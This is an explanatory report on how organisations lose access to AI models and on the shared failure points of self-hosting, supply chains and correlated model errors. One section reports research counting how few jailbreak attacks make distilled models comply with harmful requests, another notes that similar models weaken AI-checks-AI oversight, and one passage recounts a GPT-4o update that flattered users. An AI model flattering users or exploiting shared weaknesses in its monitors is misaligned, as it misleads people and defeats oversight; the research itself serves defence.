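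Anthropic disclosed who would control it when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that a trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board. On nearly everything else, a holding company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote, and public shareholders get almost no say. This structure makes investors less likely to force a sudden change of course, but it leaves customers dependent on the judgement of a few people. The founders' control also ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so a falling-out among them could change who runs the company.

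A provider's bankruptcy can disrupt users more than the withdrawal of a single model. Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions and was once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In December it said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer, so those users stand to lose them. For adults, the change of owner matters more than any interruption, because the buyer will get their chats.

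For a Character.AI user, an open-weight model would have been only a partial substitute. It could produce a similar character, but the record of past conversations was on the company's machines. A business has the same problem if it keeps the only copies of its instructions, documents or test results inside a provider's product.

### Retired models

Providers regularly switch off old models, mainly because running them takes chips that newer models could use. This is by far the most common way for a customer to lose a model, and the easiest to prepare for. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API that July. Anthropic promised at the time to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

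People who use a provider's own app are less certain to get notice than customers who use its API. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, but businesses with API access kept the model. Because many users objected, OpenAI restored it to ChatGPT for paying customers within days, then removed it again in February 2026.

Losing a model is expensive even with three months' warning if the customer has to repeat its tests. A new model may be better on average but worse at the customer's task. A company that runs an open-weight model avoids this problem entirely, because it holds the weights and can keep the same version for ten years. A licensed copy works as well until the licence ends. A second provider does not help much, because its models are different and it retires them too. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its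 publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep selling access to them.

### Customers cut off by region or for competing

Providers sometimes withdraw a model from only one group of customers. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places. Chinese developers had about two weeks' warning before losing models they were using, and Chinese AI companies quickly offered them cheap replacements. Microsoft said its eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud, so for them a second route to the same models was enough. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operated.

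Competition can also lead a provider to cut off a customer. In June 2025 the coding-tool company Windsurf said that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf rushed to buy capacity from companies that resold Claude, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. Its users kept a working tool, though some lost their preferred model for a time. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another company bought it.

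A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had also left Windsurf without direct access to its new Claude 4 models. Windsurf could keep selling what it already sold, but programmers who wanted Claude 4 had a reason to use a rival's tool.

### Losing a model and being denied a newer one

Windsurf lost a model it was using and was also denied a newer one. A customer that loses a model in use has to find a replacement before its work piles up. If it is only denied a newer model, everything it has built still runs, and the harm comes gradually as competitors improve. Several of the events that alarmed people in 2026 were wholly or mostly denials of newer models.

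In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers kept the models they had, and a successor came out in November. The limits on GPT-5.6 also took nothing away from existing customers. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 was closer to a delayed release than the word "shutdown" implies, since few customers can have come to depend on the model in three days.

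The table compares the fallbacks for each event. It assumes that the customer had arranged them beforehand and that they had enough capacity.

| Event | Did users lose a model in use? | Open-weight model from another developer | Second provider | Privately licensed copy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 withdrawal | Yes, for nearly three weeks, though it was three days old | Would have worked, with weaker results | Would have worked, unless the order had covered it too | Perhaps for Americans; the order barred foreigners |
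| Federal ban on Claude | Yes | Would have worked | Worked for at least one contractor | No, because the ban covered Claude everywhere |
| OpenAI's board crisis | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but Microsoft had one |
| Shelved and limited releases | No | Helps only if it is as good as the withheld model | Helps only if it sells a comparable model | No, because there is no copy of the new model to hold |
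| Retired models | Yes, often with months of notice | Would avoid the problem if used from the start | A different model, so tests must be redone | Would have worked until the licence ended |
| Bans by region or on competitors | Yes | Would have worked | Worked for some customers | Depends on whether the licence allows the supplier to end it |

A second provider would have kept most of these customers working without requiring them to run their own machines. But it may not help if an order or policy covers several providers at once. An open-weight model that is already downloaded would better protect a customer outside the United States that fears such a restriction. A private copy protects more against a supplier than against a government, because a government can forbid its use without having access to the machine.

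None of the three gives a customer a model that its developer has decided not to release. Arthur Mensch objected to relying on other people's weights for this reason. An insurer whose claims system works well on last year's model loses little by waiting a few months for the next one. The delay matters more to a company that defends other firms against cyberattacks. When the US government approved Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on 26 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, who had to go on defending their systems with weaker models.

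## What a self-hosting organisation still depends on

An organisation with its own copy of a model can often keep using it after it is withdrawn. But running the copy takes chips, electricity and other companies' software, and a fault in any of these can affect many self-hosting organisations at once. Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a warning about relying on a few suppliers. The example does not fit the case for ownership well, because the software that failed ran on the customers' own machines.

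### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells a security program, called a sensor, that watches a computer for signs of attack. On Windows it runs in the innermost part of the operating system, so an error in the sensor can crash the whole computer. Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends out small files of rules describing the latest attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files did the damage:

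1. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. The code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. The first rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests used similar rules and did not expose the mismatch.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did check the 21st field. The program that screens new rules approved it, because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
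4. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. The harmful change was to data, as in Google's and Cloudflare's outages the following year, and CrowdStrike had treated data as safer than new code. Customers could delay new versions of the sensor but not these files. In Channel Futures' *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*, Albert Sessa, a senior IT support partner at Trane Technologies, asked "why do we allow any company to automatically push any updates" to so many computers. He said Trane did not let Microsoft do so. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the files in stages and given customers more control over when and where they arrive.

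CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Most of the computers that had already crashed could not run long enough to download a correction. Staff had to repair many of them one at a time, and those with encrypted disks often needed a recovery key first. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to be back online. Engineers can often repair a failed cloud service for everyone from one place, but a fault that reaches everybody's local machines can take much longer to fix.

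Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. TechTarget reported that they included computers at airlines, hospitals and government agencies, so the harm was far greater than that percentage suggests. Parametrix, which analyses cloud risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million.

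A downloaded model's weights stay the same until somebody replaces them. The risk comes from the programs around the model, especially those that update themselves. Most AI servers run Linux, which this file did not affect, but a hospital whose emergency model kept running could still have lost the Windows computers its staff used to reach it.

### The weights and the licence

Few companies make the leading open-weight models, and most of them are Chinese. The best-known are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.AI (GLM). The Chinese news outlet 观察者网 reported that 89% of US companies' spending on open-weight models goes to Chinese developers. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, points to the lack of cheap, open American alternatives.

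None of these developers can shut off a copy of a model that a customer already holds. Errors built into the weights are a separate risk, and they would still affect everyone who uses the same model.

An organisation can easily lose this advantage by not keeping its own copy of the model. Some organisations set up their machines to download the model from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, every time the machines start. If the site goes down, a running machine will keep working but fail when it next restarts. An organisation can avoid this by storing the file on its own disks, with a second copy elsewhere.

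The organisation also needs permission to use the weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that developers publish models under a variety of licences. Some permit almost any use, but others set conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for instance, gave companies based in the European Union no right to use the model's image-reading versions themselves, although they could still download the files. A licence problem would put the organisation in breach of contract or copyright, and its lawyers might then tell it to stop using the model, even though the model would still work.

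### Chips, electricity and staff

Nvidia designs over 80% of the graphics processors used for AI, so an organisation that leaves a large provider will probably still depend on the same chip company as that provider. Installed chips keep working even if Nvidia stops selling them. The dependence becomes a problem when a chip breaks or the organisation needs more, so a general shortage would affect buyers over months.

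Local deployment would lose much of its value as protection against a foreign state if governments required chips to have kill switches that could disable them remotely. In 2025, a bill in the US Senate proposed that advanced chips sold abroad should be able to confirm their location, and Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in its products. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches.

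Organisations that self-host on rented machines are more exposed to government restrictions. Chinese AI companies had been getting around US export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power in this way, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A Chinese company can therefore lose its rented machines even if it holds its own model weights.

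Companies elsewhere can still buy and rent the chips, and the rule may have helped them a little. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. By one index, the rental price of Nvidia's B300 processor fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, but one month of figures is too little to show that the rule caused the drop.

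Electricity is a more immediate weakness. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than many office backup batteries can supply for long. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, any local server there without a generator or a large battery would have stopped. A provider's data centre in Ireland would have kept running, but customers without power or a working network could not have reached it. Local deployment does better when the internet connection fails but the power stays on, because people in the building can still use the model.

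A self-hosting organisation also needs someone who understands the machine. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium worried about a shortage of such people, and a small firm may have only one. If that person leaves, the model keeps running, but the next fault may last for days. Firms will usually have this trouble at different times, but after a fault like CrowdStrike's they all need help on the same morning, as do those that planned to borrow staff from a contractor.

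### Software that many organisations share

A self-hosting organisation needs serving software to load the model's weights into the chips' memory, accept requests and return the answers. Large installations often use the free program vLLM. People with smaller machines often use Ollama, whose developers originally built it on another free program, llama.cpp. A fault in llama.cpp could therefore have reached Ollama's users.

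Competing programs can also share weaknesses. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported very similar flaws in serving programs from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as in vLLM and its competitor SGLang. Programmers had copied the flawed code from one project into another. Two firms that chose different serving software to avoid failing together could have had the same weakness.

The best-documented compromise so far involved LiteLLM, a free package that lets an application send requests in a single format to models from many companies or to a model on the user's own server. A business that wants to switch between a rented model and a local fallback needs something like this. Users download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*. Some don't know they have it because toolkits for building AI applications,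 such as DSPy and CrewAI, can install it automatically, according to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

On 24 March 2026, attackers who had obtained the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM released two containing code that stole passwords and access keys. By LiteLLM's account, the first appeared at 10:39 UTC and both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the site that distributes the package, blocked them. In its first notice, reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the project traced the breach to Trivy, a security scanner that its developers used to check their own software.

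OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated routines developers use to build and test programs. The number of pipelines is hard to interpret. Users would normally download LiteLLM about 90,000 times in 40 minutes, and many of those downloads would be of older versions. The 434,000 figure must therefore count more than direct downloads, and may include pipelines that were only at risk. Comparitech puts the number of stolen credentials at around 500,000.

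The malicious code was written to steal keys, so most victims' models would have kept working. But a victim had to assume that the attackers had every key on the affected machine, and replace them all. If a business used LiteLLM to reach two providers and its own server, the keys to all three could have been on that machine. The theft would then have compromised the main service and its fallback together, even though the models had different developers and ran on different machines.

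Organisations that used LiteLLM's ready-made server package were unaffected because it specified the exact version of each component to install. Waiting a week before installing any update would have protected the others. The same delay would have protected CrowdStrike's customers if they had been able to apply it to the company's files, because CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty one within hours.

Delaying updates is risky because some repair weaknesses that attackers already know about, and week-old security rules may miss the newest attacks. A sensible compromise is to install urgent repairs quickly on a test machine, then on a few others, and to update the fallback after the main system so that one bad update cannot disable both. An organisation that runs its own model has to do this work, which a provider would otherwise do for it.

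### Servers that anyone can reach

Some people who run their own models leave them open to strangers. The best survey of this problem is *Silent Brothers*, by the security company SentinelOne and Censys, a firm that scans the internet for connected machines. The two companies looked for computers running Ollama that anyone on the internet could reach.

SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that researchers found 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Some were on home connections and others in commercial data centres. China had the most, with just over 30% (The Hacker News, 2026). Nearly half were set up to use tools, so the model could do things such as run code or contact other systems, as well as write text.

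Owners usually expose their models to the internet by mistake. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can change that setting to use it from another computer, but if nothing else blocks outside connections, anyone on the internet can use it too. Strangers can then take up the machine's capacity when its owner needs it. If the model can use tools, they may also be able to reach the owner's other systems through it.

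The total overstates how many servers were exposed at any one time, because it includes every server that appeared during nearly ten months of scanning. About 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity. Many of the rest probably belonged to hobbyists, whose failure would do the economy little harm. The scan also cannot find properly protected servers, so it does not show what share of self-hosting organisations leave theirs exposed.

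Running a model locally does not by itself make a small firm safer. A bank with a security department can put its server behind the same defences as its other systems, but a dental practice that follows an online guide may not. An attacker who found a serious flaw in the local-model software Ollama could use it against thousands of exposed machines in one day, even if no company had sent out a bad update. A breach at a large provider could harm even more customers, but the provider employs people to watch for one.

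### Whether a successor will come

A model downloaded today will work in five years if the organisation can still run the software and replace broken chips. But it will gradually fall behind newer models, and the information it learned from will go out of date. The organisation can train it further on its own documents, but few organisations could build a successor, so most depend on a developer continuing to publish weights and on governments allowing it.

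China's position matters most because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV listed the thresholds for large models. The controls would apply to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act), had more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. China would ban all exports of models trained on what it classes as "core data".

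The draft names no models. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

What the controls would mean for a foreign user depends on how the user obtains the model:

- Weights that are already public are exempt, according to the announcement from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).
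- A new open-source release of controlled technology would need a licence, but the ministry told Xinhua that approval would be automatic and almost immediate.
- API access, apps and websites would be outside the controls, as would small versions of a model that run on a user's own device.
- Deploying a restricted model on machines abroad would need a licence. The process would be easier where the risk is low, for instance if the Chinese developer used its own cloud.

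These export controls reverse the usual argument for holding a copy of a model. A foreign hospital could rent one of China's restricted models through an API without an export licence, but the developer would need a licence to install a private copy in the hospital's building. Weights that are already public would be safest, because the controls would not apply to them.

Even when approval is automatic, a government can slow it down. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised users that summer to stop assuming they would have access to every future Chinese model. But Trivium China noted that President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source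 AI in July. According to the CCTV-affiliated account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week of the October announcement and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. For now, China seems to want foreigners to use its open models while keeping the power to withhold any of them.

American policy may delay the next models sooner than Chinese policy does. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers suppliers outside China. The company normally releases a major model every six months. People familiar with it told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if the November rule cuts off its overseas computing entirely, so Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,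 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

A longer interval matters even if each new model is as good as it would have been. Suppose that a Kimi model is four months behind the best closed model on the day it appears. With a release every six months, an organisation that always runs the latest Kimi is seven months behind on average and ten at worst. With a release every twelve months, it is ten months behind on average and sixteen at worst. (The four months is an illustration.)

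The organisation could move to another developer's model, but the same rule affects Z.AI. The Business Times reports that its GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Some progress in open-weight models has therefore depended on access to the closed models they are meant to replace. Even after Z.AI gets the American chips it is waiting for, GLM-5.5 could need a Chinese export licence because it will have about 3 trillion parameters.

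These reports come from unnamed people. Shortages can also push developers towards better designs. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, self-hosting organisations benefit, because a smaller model needs fewer chips. Even so, the reports show that an organisation using Chinese weights still depends on American decisions. The US government can stop a rented model in an evening, as it did in June, and it can delay the next open-weight one.

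### Which failures would come together

The table covers a self-hosting organisation that already has a working model. "Immediate" means that work could stop the same day.

| Link | Typical failure | Immediate or gradual | Would it hit many users together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The only copy is lost or damaged | Immediate | No |
| Licence | The organisation does not meet the terms | Gradual | Only users in the same position, such as those in one region |
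| Chips already installed | A processor breaks | Immediate | No |
| New chips | Shortage or export restriction | Gradual | Yes |
| Rented machines, if the organisation does not own its own | Cloud outage, or a government restriction | Immediate | Yes |
| Serving and connecting software | Bad update, or an attack on a shared flaw | Immediate | Yes, though fewer if users update at different times |
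| Security software that updates itself | Faulty file | Immediate | Yes |
| Staff | The only expert leaves | Gradual, unless something is already broken | No, but a shared fault makes everyone need help at once |
| Electricity | Power cut | Immediate, once any batteries run out | Yes, within the affected area |
| Successor models | The developer stops publishing, or a government delays it | Gradual | Yes |

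## Do locally run models make different mistakes?

Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes wherever they run, because moving a model to another machine does not change what it has learned. Suppose a model misreads an unusual clause in flood insurance policies. Every insurer that uses it to assess claims will tend to refuse the same claimants, whether it rents the model or runs its own copy. None of the insurers' monitoring systems will report a fault, because the model still answers every request on time.

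A firm might try to catch such errors by asking several models. If three models are each wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If their errors are identical, all three are wrong on 10%, and the second and third models add nothing. Real models share some of their errors, so the rate at which all three are wrong falls between these two figures.

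The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, in health care, finance and education at once. It adds that "ostensibly independent models may share vulnerabilities", because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. The 2025 edition noted that there was no established method for estimating the effects of such a failure.

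### When a more accurate shared algorithm makes everyone worse off

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than whatever each firm would otherwise use and nothing unexpected happens.

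In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor, who supplies the same one to both firms. The proof needs two conditions:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
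2. The firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does, even though the two would hire better people in total if neither used it. When both use the shared ranking, the second firm to choose has to take the runner-up on the list its rival has just used, including any mistake in that list, whereas its own ranking would give it a fresh assessment.

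A small example shows the effect. Three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. (In both, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of applicants in the wrong order. The factor is 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the shared one.)

| Rankings used | Average value of firm A's hire | Average value of firm B's hire |
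|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| Only A uses the shared ranking | 1.277 | 1.229 |
| Both use the shared ranking | 1.236 | 1.236 |

Firm A gains by switching to the shared ranking. Firm B then gains by switching too, but both end up worse off than when they started. The loss here is less than half a percent.

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without a job whichever algorithms the firms use.

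Defenders of shared algorithms take seriously the objection that separate algorithms provide more information, but they give three replies. First, separate algorithms make similar errors, so they add less new information than the theory assumes. Second, firms that can choose their methods will look for independent information when it is profitable, and in one model of such firms, the total value of their hires is always at least half of the best possible. Third, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also puts a limit on the loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

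Their third reply is that a single algorithm can combine all the separate ones into an ensemble. In their simulation, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using estimates of quality that contained random errors. Firms hired the weakest candidates when they all used the same single estimate, better ones when they used separate estimates, and slightly better ones still when they all used the average of those separate estimates.

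An ensemble can therefore match a set of separate algorithms, but someone has to build those algorithms first, which Hedden and Raghavan concede may be impractical. They have more trouble answering the objection that firms sharing all their information may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results, while separate groups are more likely to keep trying it.

Hedden and Raghavan's defence is strongest for hiring, where firms cannot all make the same choice because only one can hire each applicant. But many hospitals can all give the same wrong dose, and Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. The flood insurance example has the same difficulty, since one insurer's wrongful refusal does not make another's less likely.

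### How often models make the same mistake

The largest set of measurements is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

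Having the same developer raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on Stanford's leaderboard and 7 on Hugging Face's, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to the questions, since very different models can choose the same plausible wrong answer.

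Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the quarter of applicants their model rates highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none. If they all used one model for the same job, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the comparison suggests that using different models helps a great deal, although the models' choices are still far from independent.

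Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether similarity rises with ability. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and its cause remains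 uncertain.

The same pattern appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.7. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, but in reliability engineering, too, pairwise failures are a poor guide to how often all components fail together.

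Taking a majority vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

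AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving exactly together. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events mislead all forecasters.

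### What models inherit through distillation

Distillation may make models more alike, because many developers train theirs on the answers of the same few leading models, known as teachers.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether models with a common teacher model also share weaknesses. They counted how many different attacks it takes to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. If the models share weaknesses, fewer attacks are needed.

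Researchers measured two groups of open-weight models before and after training them on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Group | Attacks needed before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them versions of Qwen | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

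In a third group of ten small models, each model's resistance to attack fell by about 5%, but the group's resistance fell by 15%, measured by the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the models. Anyone testing the models one at a time would have missed most of the change. The attack counts are estimates, because a better search might find a smaller set of attacks that compromises the same share of models. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards regardless of the teacher, which may explain part of the fall.

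If a firm rents Claude and keeps a model trained on Claude's outputs as a fallback, the two models may share some weaknesses even if they come from different suppliers and run on different machines. The experiment measured resistance to attack, so it is only a plausible guess that ordinary mistakes also pass from the teacher model to the student.

### One open model on a thousand machines

If a thousand firms each run the same open-weight model on their own servers, most of their outages will happen at different times, but their models will still make the same mistakes.

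| Arrangement for a thousand firms | Do outages coincide? | Do errors coincide? |
|---|---|---|
| All rent one model | Yes | Yes |
| Each runs its own copy of one open-weight model | Mostly not, unless the copies share software or power | Yes |
| They rent from several providers | Sometimes | Often |
| They run open-weight models from several developers | Mostly not, with the same exceptions | Often, but less than with one model |

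The effect is large in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked small models to make rough numerical estimates. Two answers from one model had errors with a correlation of 0.91, and answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

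Using different models helps on this task, but thirty answers from different models are still worth only about 1.7 independent opinions, compared with about 1.1 for thirty answers from one model.

Firms usually give their models different instructions, but this may not make the models' errors differ much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about a mathematics competition, had one model use different reasoning strategies on the same problem, but this did not vary its errors as hoped. Firms' instructions may differ more than those strategies did, particularly if each firm supplies its own documents, but it would be unwise to assume without testing that this makes their models' errors more varied.

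Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, seems to make models' errors only slightly less alike. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small open-weight models as judges, and the average correlation between their errors fell from 0.174 to 0.153. A bank that trained a model on its own records might change the model's errors more. But if many firms fine-tune their models on the outputs of one leading model, those models may become more alike, as in the distillation experiment.

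Using models from different developers does not always make their mistakes less alike. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI-written software, calls different vendor names weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same models. One study it cites found that combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent.

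In the most encouraging result for local deployment, Hossain and colleagues found that leading closed models and small open-weight models shared few errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07. But the leading models were right about 89% of the time and the small ones about 66%. At those rates, a small local model used as a checker would catch more than half of the leading model's mistakes and raise nearly five false alarms for each mistake it caught. A more accurate local model would raise fewer false alarms, but if Goel and colleagues are right about the effect of capability, it would also share more of the leading model's mistakes.

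Mixing models improved the final decision on safety questions but not on general ones. On general questions, a vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger panel that included small open-weight models. On safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the larger panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

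A check that does not use a language model could be more independent than another model. The insurer could have a person review a random sample of refused claims, or use a simple program to compare each payment with the policy limit. Firms that use several AI agents need to be especially careful, because agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "monoculture collapse". If one agent drafts a decision and another built on the same model approves it, the approval is weak evidence that the decision is right.

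### Unannounced changes and missed fixes

A provider can change a rented model without telling its customers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the model began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. Many providers let API customers choose a dated version of a model, which protects those customers from planned updates until the provider retires that version.

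A dated version gives less protection against faults in the provider's systems. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that three such faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak. Customers could not easily tell whether the model had changed or their own software was at fault.

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model decides when the model changes. It can still change the answers by accident, for instance by installing faulty serving software or compressing the weights to fit a smaller machine. Compression can change individual answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same. But each of these accidents affects only one organisation, unless many install the same faulty software at the same time.

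The disadvantage is that corrections do not arrive automatically either. When a provider fixes a fault in a rented model, every customer can have the fix the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each organisation has to install it. If a tenth of the firms still using the faulty version replaced it each month, 28% of the original users would still have the fault after a year (0.9¹²). Some may not know that a correction exists, since a developer has no list of everyone who downloaded the weights.

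Replacing a model also takes work. The 2026 safety report notes that fixing problems after deployment is difficult because it disrupts operations. A correction can cause new errors, as Fable 5's new classifier did, and customers who rent a model cannot refuse the correction.

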